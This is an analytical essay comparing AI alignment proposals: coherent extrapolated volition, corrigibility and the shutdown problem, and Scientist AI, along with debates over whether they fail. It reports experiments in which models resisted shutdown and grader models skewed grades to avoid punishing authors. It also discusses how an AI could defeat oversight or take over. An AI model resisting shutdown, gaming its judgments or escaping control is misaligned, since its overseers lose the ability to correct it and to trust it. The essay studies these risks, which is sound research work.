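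Leike admits that much of Anthropic's scalable oversight research in 2025 focused on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress on them. He suggests that models without good research judgement could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would weed out chance results, but not a misjudgement that every copy of the model shares. The audits have a similar weakness because AI models run them. They are stronger evidence that developers can correct faults they know how to look for than that developers can judge research beyond their understanding.

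In 2022, Leike also warned that an AI able to speed up alignment research might speed up AI development even more. He expected developers to automate AI research anyway, in which case the plan wouldn't change the overall pace. But alignment research could still fall behind. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks it may be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research, where developers can measure progress by results such as revenue and try again after a failure.

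### The last piece of human work

Conitzer objects to fully automating alignment research, which he says "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does the research is itself alignment work, and the last that people will do. Once they start the process and step back, they can't change whether the combined system is aligned with humanity. He sees a possible exception if the AI could simulate people faithfully and consult the simulations, but an imperfect simulation would depend on the AI's own model of people, which is part of what they were trying to get right. He calls relying on such a process a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if developers are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway.

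*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* goes further and rejects the plan without examining its details, arguing that developers would be using an untried method on a problem that is too hard for them and whose difficulty is unknown. That seems too quick, because people often use new tools to solve problems they couldn't solve unaided. But if nobody knows how difficult the problem is, nobody knows how many generations the chain will need, and the arithmetic depends heavily on that number.

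Conitzer's objection applies less to Carlsmith's version, because Carlsmith separates automating the research from handing over control of it. People could let AI researchers work at full speed, watch the results and step in only when they found a problem. Conitzer doubts that people would keep meaningful control this way. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an AI that had labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people are unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its even more capable successor is safe.

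An assessor can ask the developers which agent will be the last whose safety assessment people could reject for reasons they understand themselves. That agent has to be aligned and good at judging successors that nobody has yet described. If the developers can't say which agent it will be, they don't know how much time they have to finish their part of the work.

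## Three proposals assessed from start to finish

A proposal can do well on one test and fail another, so an assessor has to apply every test to the whole plan. These three proposals are good cases because their authors expected AI to become far more capable than people. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts on what people would want after reflection. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, and Scientist AI only answers questions. For each, the assessor asks what the plan fixes in advance, what its goal favours at the limit, whether a system could learn that goal, whether successors would keep it, and who could correct a mistake.

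### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Someone who knew the diamond was in box B would not be helping Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

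An AI built to this proposal would work out a volition for the whole of humanity. It would model people's minds and predict what they would want after four changes:

- **They know more.** This corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's.
- **They think faster.** A person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- **They are more like the people they wish they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so the AI would not count it.
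- **They have grown up further together.** People form their values partly by arguing with and learning from one another, so the prediction has to include this.

The AI would then act where the predicted wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Suppose people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a good reason for the AI to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill their lives with cheesecake. He soon had doubts about building these rules into the first version, because they might make that version too hard to change. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

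Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal preference theories, and Muehlhauser and Helm preferred them to fixed moral theories, which leave out some of what people value. Yudkowsky pictures human values as a sum of 245 parts. A programmer who writes ten commandments transfers rough copies of ten parts at best, and the AI ignores the other 235. Under his proposal, the AI instead consults the minds that contain all 245. The proposal also allows for moral progress, whereas an AI with the typical values of 1800 might have preserved slavery. If people, on reflection, would not want such an AI, it replaces itself or shuts down.

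Greater power should help this AI, because more knowledge makes its predictions more accurate. The extrapolation also starts from people as they are today, so the AI gains nothing by rewiring them to want less. But Yudkowsky admits that even a correct extrapolation might give a terrible answer. If only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80% might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality, and he expects that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

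### Whom to include and how to extrapolate

Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to include chimpanzees, so anyone left out at the start depends on the people who were included. He prefers a collective volition partly because of infants. If the AI extrapolated each person separately, an infant might never come to want an adult human life, because a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain that aim. He also argues that a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but people extrapolated separately could never agree to redesign the whole system.

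The order of the changes can also affect the answer. Suppose a woman admires people whose faith never wavers. If the AI first gives her new facts, she may stop admiring them, but if it first makes her more like them, she may keep admiring them even after learning the same facts. Yudkowsky would let programmers try at most about three reasonable versions. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen would give them four.

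He doesn't explain how to build the system. A version trained to extrapolate volitions would need examples, and people can supply reliable ones only for short extrapolations. Fred will agree that he wanted box B as soon as someone shows him the diamond. Other volitions would make sense to him only after years of education, and he might never understand some of them. The AI would therefore have to generalise from cases people can check to the ones where they most need its help.

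### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the extrapolation would converge, because the AI can predict only a range of possible futures and there may be no single volition that fits them all. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail safely. He expects more agreement than current politics suggests, because the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. Hibbard replied that a safe failure wouldn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence another way. That seems right, so the proposal can't protect people by itself.

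Hibbard also asked what would motivate the system before it was intelligent enough to work out anyone's volition. He thought efficient learning needs rewards, and Yudkowsky had not said what they would be. This objection has become more important because developers now train AI systems with rewards. A system trained this way may acquire other goals long before it can work out anyone's volition.

Hibbard's other points are weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of mocking machines that recognise smiles while relying on one that recognises screams. But Yudkowsky's AI would predict people's choices from models of their minds, and the scream was a figure of speech for their objections. Hibbard also thought the plan assumed a final state of human history, but in a 2004 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky had said that the collective volition might change its own procedure or write something other than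 a Friendly AI. Still, Hibbard wanted people and the AI to keep interacting, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would rely mainly on its predictions of people.

The first version is especially important because it judges the rewrite that replaces it. Yudkowsky notes that different starting definitions might settle into different end points, each acceptable by its own standards. A mistake in the first definition could therefore persist through later rewrites.

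People could correct such a mistake only before the final launch. Yudkowsky suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, which would let the programmers cancel the project but not steer the result. He also explains that the judge's job would be hard because a good future might horrify a decent person. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, for example, so a judge's horror would be poor evidence that the AI had failed.

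Coherent extrapolated volition is a better goal for a very powerful AI than a fixed moral theory, but it is not yet a plan anyone could implement. Its weakest step is the extrapolation, because people can't check the answers that differ most from what they already think.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, assume that programmers will probably get the AI's goal wrong at first. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to fix it, which requires at least the following:

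- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and creates only agents that are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues want an AI that has no incentive to mislead people. Adding penalties for deception to the AI's goal doesn't achieve this, because the AI would still gain by misleading people in ways the penalties didn't cover. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

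*Corrigibility* studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues a normal goal, *U*<sub>N</sub>, until someone presses the button, and then a shutdown goal, *U*<sub>S</sub>. The difficulty is deciding how many points to give a successful shutdown. Suppose the traffic AI expects 10 points from normal operation, and there is a 50% chance that the engineer will press the button. The AI can hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or provoke the engineer, which raises it to 90%. Either action lowers its normal performance by one point. The table shows the AI's expected score.

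| Action | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 10 | With utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide the fault | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Provoke the engineer | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the AI hides the fault, and if it is worth too much, the AI provokes the engineer. A value of 10 works here, but the right value changes whenever the AI's prospects change. Utility indifference is a method for adjusting the value automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed it for an AI whose makers can blow it up if it turns against them. When someone presses the button, the AI gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

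f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed, a]

E means expected value. The first term gives the AI the score it would have expected without the press, and the second cancels the score it expects from shutting down. The AI therefore expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of a press. After a press, the correction is fixed, so the AI can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

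Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to keep its off switch even when it can rewrite itself. Soares and colleagues proved that their version of the method does not meet this requirement. Suppose the traffic AI can write two versions of its toll software. One obeys the off switch and is worth 10 points in normal operation and 0 in a shutdown. The other ignores the switch and is worth 10.01 in normal operation and −1,000 in a shutdown. If the AI chooses the second, the correction rises to 1,010.01, which brings the shutdown value up to 10.01 as well. The first version is worth only 10 in either case after correction, so the AI chooses the second and gives up its off switch to gain 0.01 points.

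The method also rewards the AI for what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the coin has landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the AI expects 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An AI that couldn't reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad news so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. The failure with successors seemed harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that makes the method work.

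### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it acts on the current preferences of the people it works for, including their preference to be able to correct it. This is broader than obeying a button. If they want the AI to be more corrigible, it should help to make itself so. He concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that developers would need to build only a roughly corrigible system, and its successors would become more corrigible.

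The claim depends on whether each version corrects more error than it adds. Suppose a fault has size 0.3, and each new version removes a fifth of the fault it inherits but adds 0.02 of its own. The fault then shrinks towards 0.1. If the versions correct nothing, it grows to 1.3 after 50 generations, and faster still if the fault makes each version worse at noticing faults. Christiano's argument therefore has to hold for each serious kind of fault, since an AI might correct its factual mistakes reliably while becoming less honest about its motives.

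Supporters point out that most goals give an AI a reason to protect those goals from change, while corrigibility does not. An almost corrigible AI might therefore accept the remaining correction. Critics reply that people can't measure corrigibility well enough to push a system towards it, because the same behaviour can come from different motives. One critic imagines an AI that resolves to always help its supervisor unless she someday tries to hurt one of her friends. That AI is no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless and may never affect its behaviour.

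Another critic compares the AI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. Many different programs would allow further reprogramming, so the set of correctable states is broad. But nothing pulls the probe back towards the middle of that set. An awkward program makes the next correction harder, and one that disables the radio makes it impossible.

Christiano's claim is most convincing for faults that people can notice and describe, and least convincing for faults in how the AI interprets or reports corrections, because those would weaken the process meant to remove them. Some people who accept that the basin exists still think developers should train for corrigibility directly, since an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences may never enter the basin.

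### Formal results since 2024

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the assumption that the agent judges tampering with the shutdown button only by its results. He compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that something is badly wrong, and an AI that respects people's wishes would also mind disobeying one. This is a good reply to the claim that almost any competent AI would resist shutdown. But it applies only to an AI that already cares about people's wishes, whereas corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the AI's goal is wrong.

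Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the problem. They don't show what a model would do if it had a strong reason to disobey, or whether it would build an obedient successor.

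One possible remedy is to train agents not to care how long they run. Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in small grid games where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. They rewarded the agent for doing well within whatever time it had and for making short and long runs equally likely. They measured the second property with this formula, where *p* is the probability of each length:

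neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a 50% chance. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both measures. Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. Developers competing for customers might not accept that loss.

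In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers environments where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward, and where the reward mistakenly gives positive scores to some disasters. He shows that no single reward can meet all the conditions Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown problem in every such environment. He instead gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

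The weights on these goals have to be far enough apart. Suppose they are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting for a person's approval scores 10 and acting without it scores −10, a difference of 20. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together change the score by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so the agent waits however useful the task is.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create copies of themselves, which addresses the condition that utility indifference failed to meet. If the agent learns each goal almost correctly, the chance of a violation stays small. But his proof for a single decision assumes that the error is small in every situation, and a powerful optimiser may find situations where it is large. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after someone has tampered with it.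 A corrigible agent can still do more harm than good if its overseer doesn't intervene when they should.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a new one. Its definition requires only that the agent eventually shuts down, so an agent could meet it even after resisting for a while or manipulating the people deciding whether to shut it down. The paper still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

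At the limit, a corrigible AI would do whatever the people controlling it asked, so the outcome would depend on who they were and how well they understood the AI. Corrigibility is still worth having because it can make mistakes in the rest of a proposal survivable. Its weakest step is inheritance. Utility indifference gives the AI no reason to build corrigible successors, and the newer proofs assume that the AI has learned its goals almost perfectly.

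### Scientist AI

Both earlier proposals are for an AI that acts in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would instead develop theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own.

To keep the AI from choosing forecasts for their effects, the developers would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world. Suppose a city instead rewarded an AI whenever its forecasts of fuel shortages came true. A published warning can send drivers rushing to fill their tanks and cause the shortage it predicted, so the AI might learn to issue warnings that cause shortages. Scoring it only on data it can't influence removes that incentive. The city can also ask a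 counterfactual question, such as how much fuel would be left if nobody saw the forecast, but it may need to know what will happen after people do see it.

Scientist AI would pass the Omni Test if training produced what its designers intended. Knowing every fact would only improve its answers, and the power to bring about any outcome would do no harm if it had no preference among outcomes. Prediction is easier to learn than people's extrapolated wishes because there is far more data to check it against. But the SmartVault's reporter also only answered questions, and its training could not guarantee honest answers. As Scientist AI became more capable, it would face more questions whose answers people couldn't check.

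*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using Scientist AI to help build superintelligent AI more safely, and calls this task particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. An agent with a bad goal could pass it on to the system it helps build, while a predictor would have no goal to pass on. This works best if people use each predictor to design another predictor. If they ask for an agent, they again have to solve the problem of what goal to give it. They might also create an agent by accident, for example by writing a short program that keeps asking Scientist AI which action would cut waiting times most and then carries out the answer. The combined system would pursue the goal of shorter waiting times, even though the predictor inside it was unchanged.

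A supporter can reply that people choose whether to add such a program and could first ask the predictor what would happen if they did. That is reasonable for a careful developer, but a careless or competitive one might not ask, so the proposal needs rules about use as well as a safe design.

Scientist AI could also guard an agent built by somebody else. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose the guard misses 1% of harmful actions. If an agent can try 100 different ones and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Shutting the agent down at the first block would reduce this to 1%, but false alarms would also shut down harmless agents. Even that rule might fail against an agent that could work out in advance which harmful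 actions the guard would miss.

Question-answering systems, or "Oracle AI", are an older idea. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) considered them among the most promising approaches for the medium term, but for the long term they preferred AI that learns human values or has a human-like design. Scientist AI seems to fit the same medium-term role. Of the three proposals, it depends least on the AI's values, and it could help people while they work on the others. It is weakest where predictions lead to action, because the design can't control what people or other systems do with its answers.

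### The three proposals compared

| Question | Coherent extrapolated volition | Corrigibility | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the plan fix? | A first procedure for working out what people would want, and whose wishes it uses | People's ability to correct the AI and its successors | A training objective that ignores the effects of the AI's answers |
| What does the goal favour at the limit? | Whatever people would agree on after reflection, even if it is terrible | Whatever the people in control ask for | Accurate answers, with no preferred outcome |
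| Can a system learn it? | People can check short extrapolations but not distant ones | Models can learn to obey clear requests, but tests may miss hidden exceptions | Prediction is learnable, but honesty on questions people can't check is unproven |
| Do successors keep it? | They may replace it if the current version predicts that people would want that | Not under utility indifference; Nayebi's ranked goals preserve it if the AI learns them almost perfectly | Yes, if people build another predictor with the same objective; an agent would need a new solution |
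| Who can correct it? | The programmers or a Last Judge, before the final launch | Its overseers, if they notice the mistake | Its users, if they can recognise a wrong answer |
| What is the weakest step? | Extrapolating beyond what people can check | Passing corrigibility on to successors | Turning predictions into actions |

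## Whether most proposals fail, and how far the projection can be trusted

Coherent extrapolated volition, corrigibility and Scientist AI each have a weak step that nobody has repaired. Fixed moral theories and Hibbard's machines that learn from smiles did worse. Some researchers infer from results like these that the next proposal will fail too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assessors have projected many proposals and predicted bad outcomes for them.
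2. The failures share a few causes. The goal is a proxy that breaks under strong optimisation, or training leaves open which goal the system learns, or people can't check a system more capable than they are.
3. A new proposal will probably contain at least one of these causes.
4. So a new proposal will probably fail.

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI himself, gave the name "Scary Idea" to an extreme form of the conclusion, the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced general AI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". In his essay *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, available at IEET, he complained that he had never found a clear logical argument for this claim and that readers had to construct one themselves.

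Broader conclusions need stronger arguments. An assessor can check the claim "each proposal so far fails" by going through the list of proposals. "Most proposals fail" also covers proposals that nobody has written yet, so it relies on the existing ones being a fair sample of those to come. They may not be, since many were early sketches posted for others to find flaws in. "Any proposal made with present methods fails" needs an argument that those methods have a fault no proposal can avoid, because no number of past failures would establish it.

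Past failures count more heavily against a new proposal if it shares their cause. Suppose 20 proposals have failed. If they were independent attempts with the same unknown success rate, the rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of success, or about 5%. Now suppose all 20 failed because nobody could check which goal the system had learned. A 21st proposal with the same gap will almost certainly fail, so 5% is too high. But if the 21st includes a working way to check the goal, the earlier failures are only weak evidence about it.

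### Soares's review of research plans

In 2022 Soares asked how each of about fifteen lines of research would keep an AI aimed at a human-chosen target after the "sharp left turn". This is the point at which he expects an AI's abilities to outrun its alignment.

For comparison, he imagined an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a regular lattice, yet he thinks nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI pursuing even that goal. Truth is much harder to define because it depends on what the AI communicated and what its operators understood, so he thinks a plan to make AI truthful assumes a solution to a harder version of the same problem.

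| Soares's verdict | Number | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks part of the central problem | About 3 | Theoretical work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports |
| Could help if it succeeds far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds form the same basic concepts; perhaps also very ambitious interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network |
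| Could add a little safety if other work solves the central problem | About 2 | Concept extrapolation, in which an AI extends its goal to new situations; current interpretability |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to go around it | At least 9 | Truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, narrow AI services, agreements between developers, several plans for better training, and others |

This judgment is about whether the proposals are relevant. Soares calls the problem "normally hard" and thinks the main trouble is that so few people are working on it. If a hundred largely unrelated projects were as well aimed as the work on natural abstractions, he would start to think the odds were good. If each had an independent 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Most proposals would then fail, but people would still succeed, provided they could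 tell which proposal was the good one.

Most of the review consists of imaginary conversations. Soares showed only a few of them to the people concerned and warned that he had probably misrepresented some. Several researchers replied that he had. The truthful AI paper has an appendix on alignment, whose main author said that it had never offered truthfulness as a solution to the central problem, and had warned that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties. Armstrong said that Soares had focused on a minor feature of concept extrapolation, the AI's requests for people to label ambiguous cases. The method's main aim is for the AI to generate several ways of extending its goal, including some that humanity would survive. A researcher on eliciting latent knowledge said the method doesn't depend on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know.

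Others accepted Soares's description but rejected his standard. Rohin Shah, an author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, agreed that his own approach doesn't engage much with a sharp left turn, since he thinks one is unlikely. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

Christiano complained that Soares had never described the failure concretely enough for anyone to test a plan against it. He had tried to do so himself by considering an AI that searches internally for good policies, one in which patterns of thought compete for influence, one that reasons about how to think better, and one that adopts new algorithms. He found real problems but nothing that ruled out his approach. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, objected that stating the problem precisely may be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on what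 they can already state will miss it. Christiano answered that a real pattern ought to show up in particular cases, and that he knew of no plan that would fail only because of a sharp left turn. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

The tally is therefore fair evidence that most of these plans were not designed for a sharp left turn. Whether they fail for that reason depends on whether one will happen, and the review offers no proof that it will.

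### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about present methods in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), their thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI.

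Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that nobody can look at a system's hundreds of billions of numbers and see what behaviour they produce. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen. Its aims may be a strange by-product of training, as the human craving for ice cream is of evolution. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little use for people and would defeat them in any conflict. Developers couldn't learn from that mistake, because every earlier test would have involved an AI too weak to kill everyone. They compare this to testing a Mars probe only on Earth.

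Unlike a list of failed proposals, this argument could in principle support a claim about every proposal, since the fault it describes is in the methods themselves. But its conclusion depends on every step being right. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the conclusion has a 59% chance. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To justify that figure with five such steps, each would need to be about 99.9% certain.

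Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. An AI that tried to take over might face other AIs watching its messages, better security at biology laboratories and billions of competing agents. Kraus finds it implausible that, as in the book's main story, an AI called Sable could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by the end of its training while its makers did no serious safety testing and the world had no meaningful AI regulation. He sees no good reason to expect a clean break between the last AI that people can study safely and the first that could kill them. Without such a break, careful work from one generation to the next could keep helping.

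The philosopher William MacAskill makes two of the same criticisms in a passage that the CPA (M-L), an Australian communist party, quotes in its discussion of the book. He calls the arguments from evolution weak and says the book assumes a future jump in AI progress. He adds that it confuses misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. This matters for projection because it is much easier to show that a system would do something people don't want, as a chatbot does when it flatters its users, than to show that it would kill them.

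Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects to an earlier step, saying the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. A note added to the review describes an Anthropic experiment that might support the book. When models grading transcripts learned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of their grades were positive, compared with only 3% when they learned that a positive grade would. The models seem to have changed their judgements to prevent the punishment, which is some evidence that they care about outcomes, though far from evidence of a lasting plan to gain power.

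In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and says it doesn't fully explain its premises. Their other work may therefore explain some of what the book leaves out. But it doesn't seem to justify the assumed jump in ability, since Christiano and Shah know the earlier writing well and still don't find the sharp left turn convincing.

### Whether projection can tell good proposals from bad

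Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online supplement that "humans simply can't tell which proposed solutions" to alignment are right or wrong, as Kraus notes. If so, people may also wrongly condemn a proposal. Finding a fatal flaw is often easier than proving there is none, but this helps only if critics don't find equally convincing flaws in sound proposals.

Suppose 20% of proposals are good, and an assessor's projections lead them to reject 95% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. Out of 100 proposals, the assessor rejects 76 bad ones and 16 good ones. A rejected proposal therefore has a 16/92, or about 17%, chance of being good, barely below the 20% the assessor started with.

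| Share of good proposals that the projection condemns | Chance that a condemned proposal is good | Chance that a cleared proposal is good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

Even in the first row, where a rejection is very weak evidence against a proposal, passing the projection is informative, because only 5% of bad proposals pass.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Doctors measure how often a test gives false alarms by using it on healthy people, but there is no superintelligence known to be safe. The false-alarm rate could well be high, because an assessor needs only one possible failure to condemn a proposal, and a determined critic might find one in any proposal. In the game between builder and breaker, for example, even an unlikely failure counts as a defeat for the builder.

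People and institutions come closest to being known cases. Clymer thinks most humans would fail his "god emperor test" if they had absolute power. Pope was more hopeful. In a comment on Soares's review, he argued that a person who likes dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power, though he expected many people to harm themselves by reckless self-modification. Courts often work tolerably well because other people can appeal rulings, replace judges or change the law. An ordinary court would probably fail too if nobody could do these things and its judges could enforce any ruling.

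A defender of the test can say that these results are correct, since nobody should give a court unlimited power, and rulers who came close to having it have often behaved terribly. That seems right, but then failing the test shows only that something needs limits on its power. The assessor still has to ask whether those limits would hold, and for a superintelligence they might not.

Transformer's *Book Review* says Yudkowsky and Soares can't convincingly explain why humans, who have overwhelming power over monkeys, keep them around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. The example shows that great power and different aims don't always lead to extermination, but it is limited comfort, since people have also cleared a great deal of forest where monkeys lived.

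### Designs unlike those that people build

Many of the projected disasters involve a machine that maximises a fixed goal. In *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) argues that such cases refute a few simplistic designs but reveal little about AI in general. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that forces people to smile. Goertzel suggests that a system could instead absorb human values through long interaction with people, though he admits that it might still learn the wrong lessons.

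Goertzel also rejects arguments that rely on a "random mind" from the space of all possible minds. Such a mind might well be indifferent to people, but engineers design and teach minds rather than picking them at random, and later versions develop from there. He thinks Bostrom shows that disaster is possible and then writes as if it were the default outcome. He points out that physics also allows a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about that because it is so unlikely.

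This is a good objection to a high estimate of the danger, but it doesn't justify a low one. Goertzel himself agrees that a human-level AI free to modify itself would probably stop pursuing its original goals. He disagrees mainly about whether the result would kill everyone. Goertzel and Pitt had earlier accepted, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee friendliness, but they denied that the only options left were holding AI back and plunging ahead.

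Language models partly support his view, since they learn from human writing and are nothing like random minds. But the results on proxies and learned goals still hold, because they don't depend on an AI having a fixed, written goal.

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala made a similar argument in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), about the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to complete a theory of Friendly AI before building a machine based on it. Fox and Sotala replied that existing designs for general AI were big, messy systems with various human-like drives, and that a team willing to use imperfect methods would finish first. Safety measures for messy systems would then be the ones that mattered. Even a provably safe design would need them, because the proof might be wrong and the programmers would have to make compromises.

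They compared a strategy that has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with one that has a 40% chance of producing a method that is only 40% likely to keep people safe. On these numbers the second strategy is more likely to keep people safe, at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, but they wanted researchers to pursue both.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many ideas he knew had no chance of working, though their inventors thought they might have a 40% chance. He thought people reached such estimates by not looking closely enough, and so missed problems such as a small risk that each self-modification would change the system's goals. He advised them to pick a smaller problem that they could solve and know they had solved.

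If Yudkowsky is right, the 16% becomes zero. If we accept the 10%, the imperfect strategy is better only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that Fox and Sotala's figures are right. Neither side offered a way to settle this. Fox and Sotala warned that people who say 99% from intuition should usually say 70%. This applies to Yudkowsky's certainty as well as to other people's optimism.

### Which kind of future to project

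Conitzer has a more basic doubt about whether people know what they are trying to predict. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One member withdrew because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, some fairly concrete, such as repairing weaknesses in cybersecurity, and some very broad, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was to make sure the AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

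He believes the lists varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. If self-improvement really takes off, he sees three levels:

- A much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems with ease but affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
- An AI that acts in the physical world by itself, perhaps running robot factories and building new ones, and still reasons in terms people can understand.
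- An AI that thinks about the world in a way people can't follow, so they see things changing without knowing what is happening.

At the third level, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help at the first level but hardly matter at the third. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone could argue that one level is more likely than another. He thinks people don't yet know how to reason coherently about the question, and he would want that settled before anyone goes ahead.

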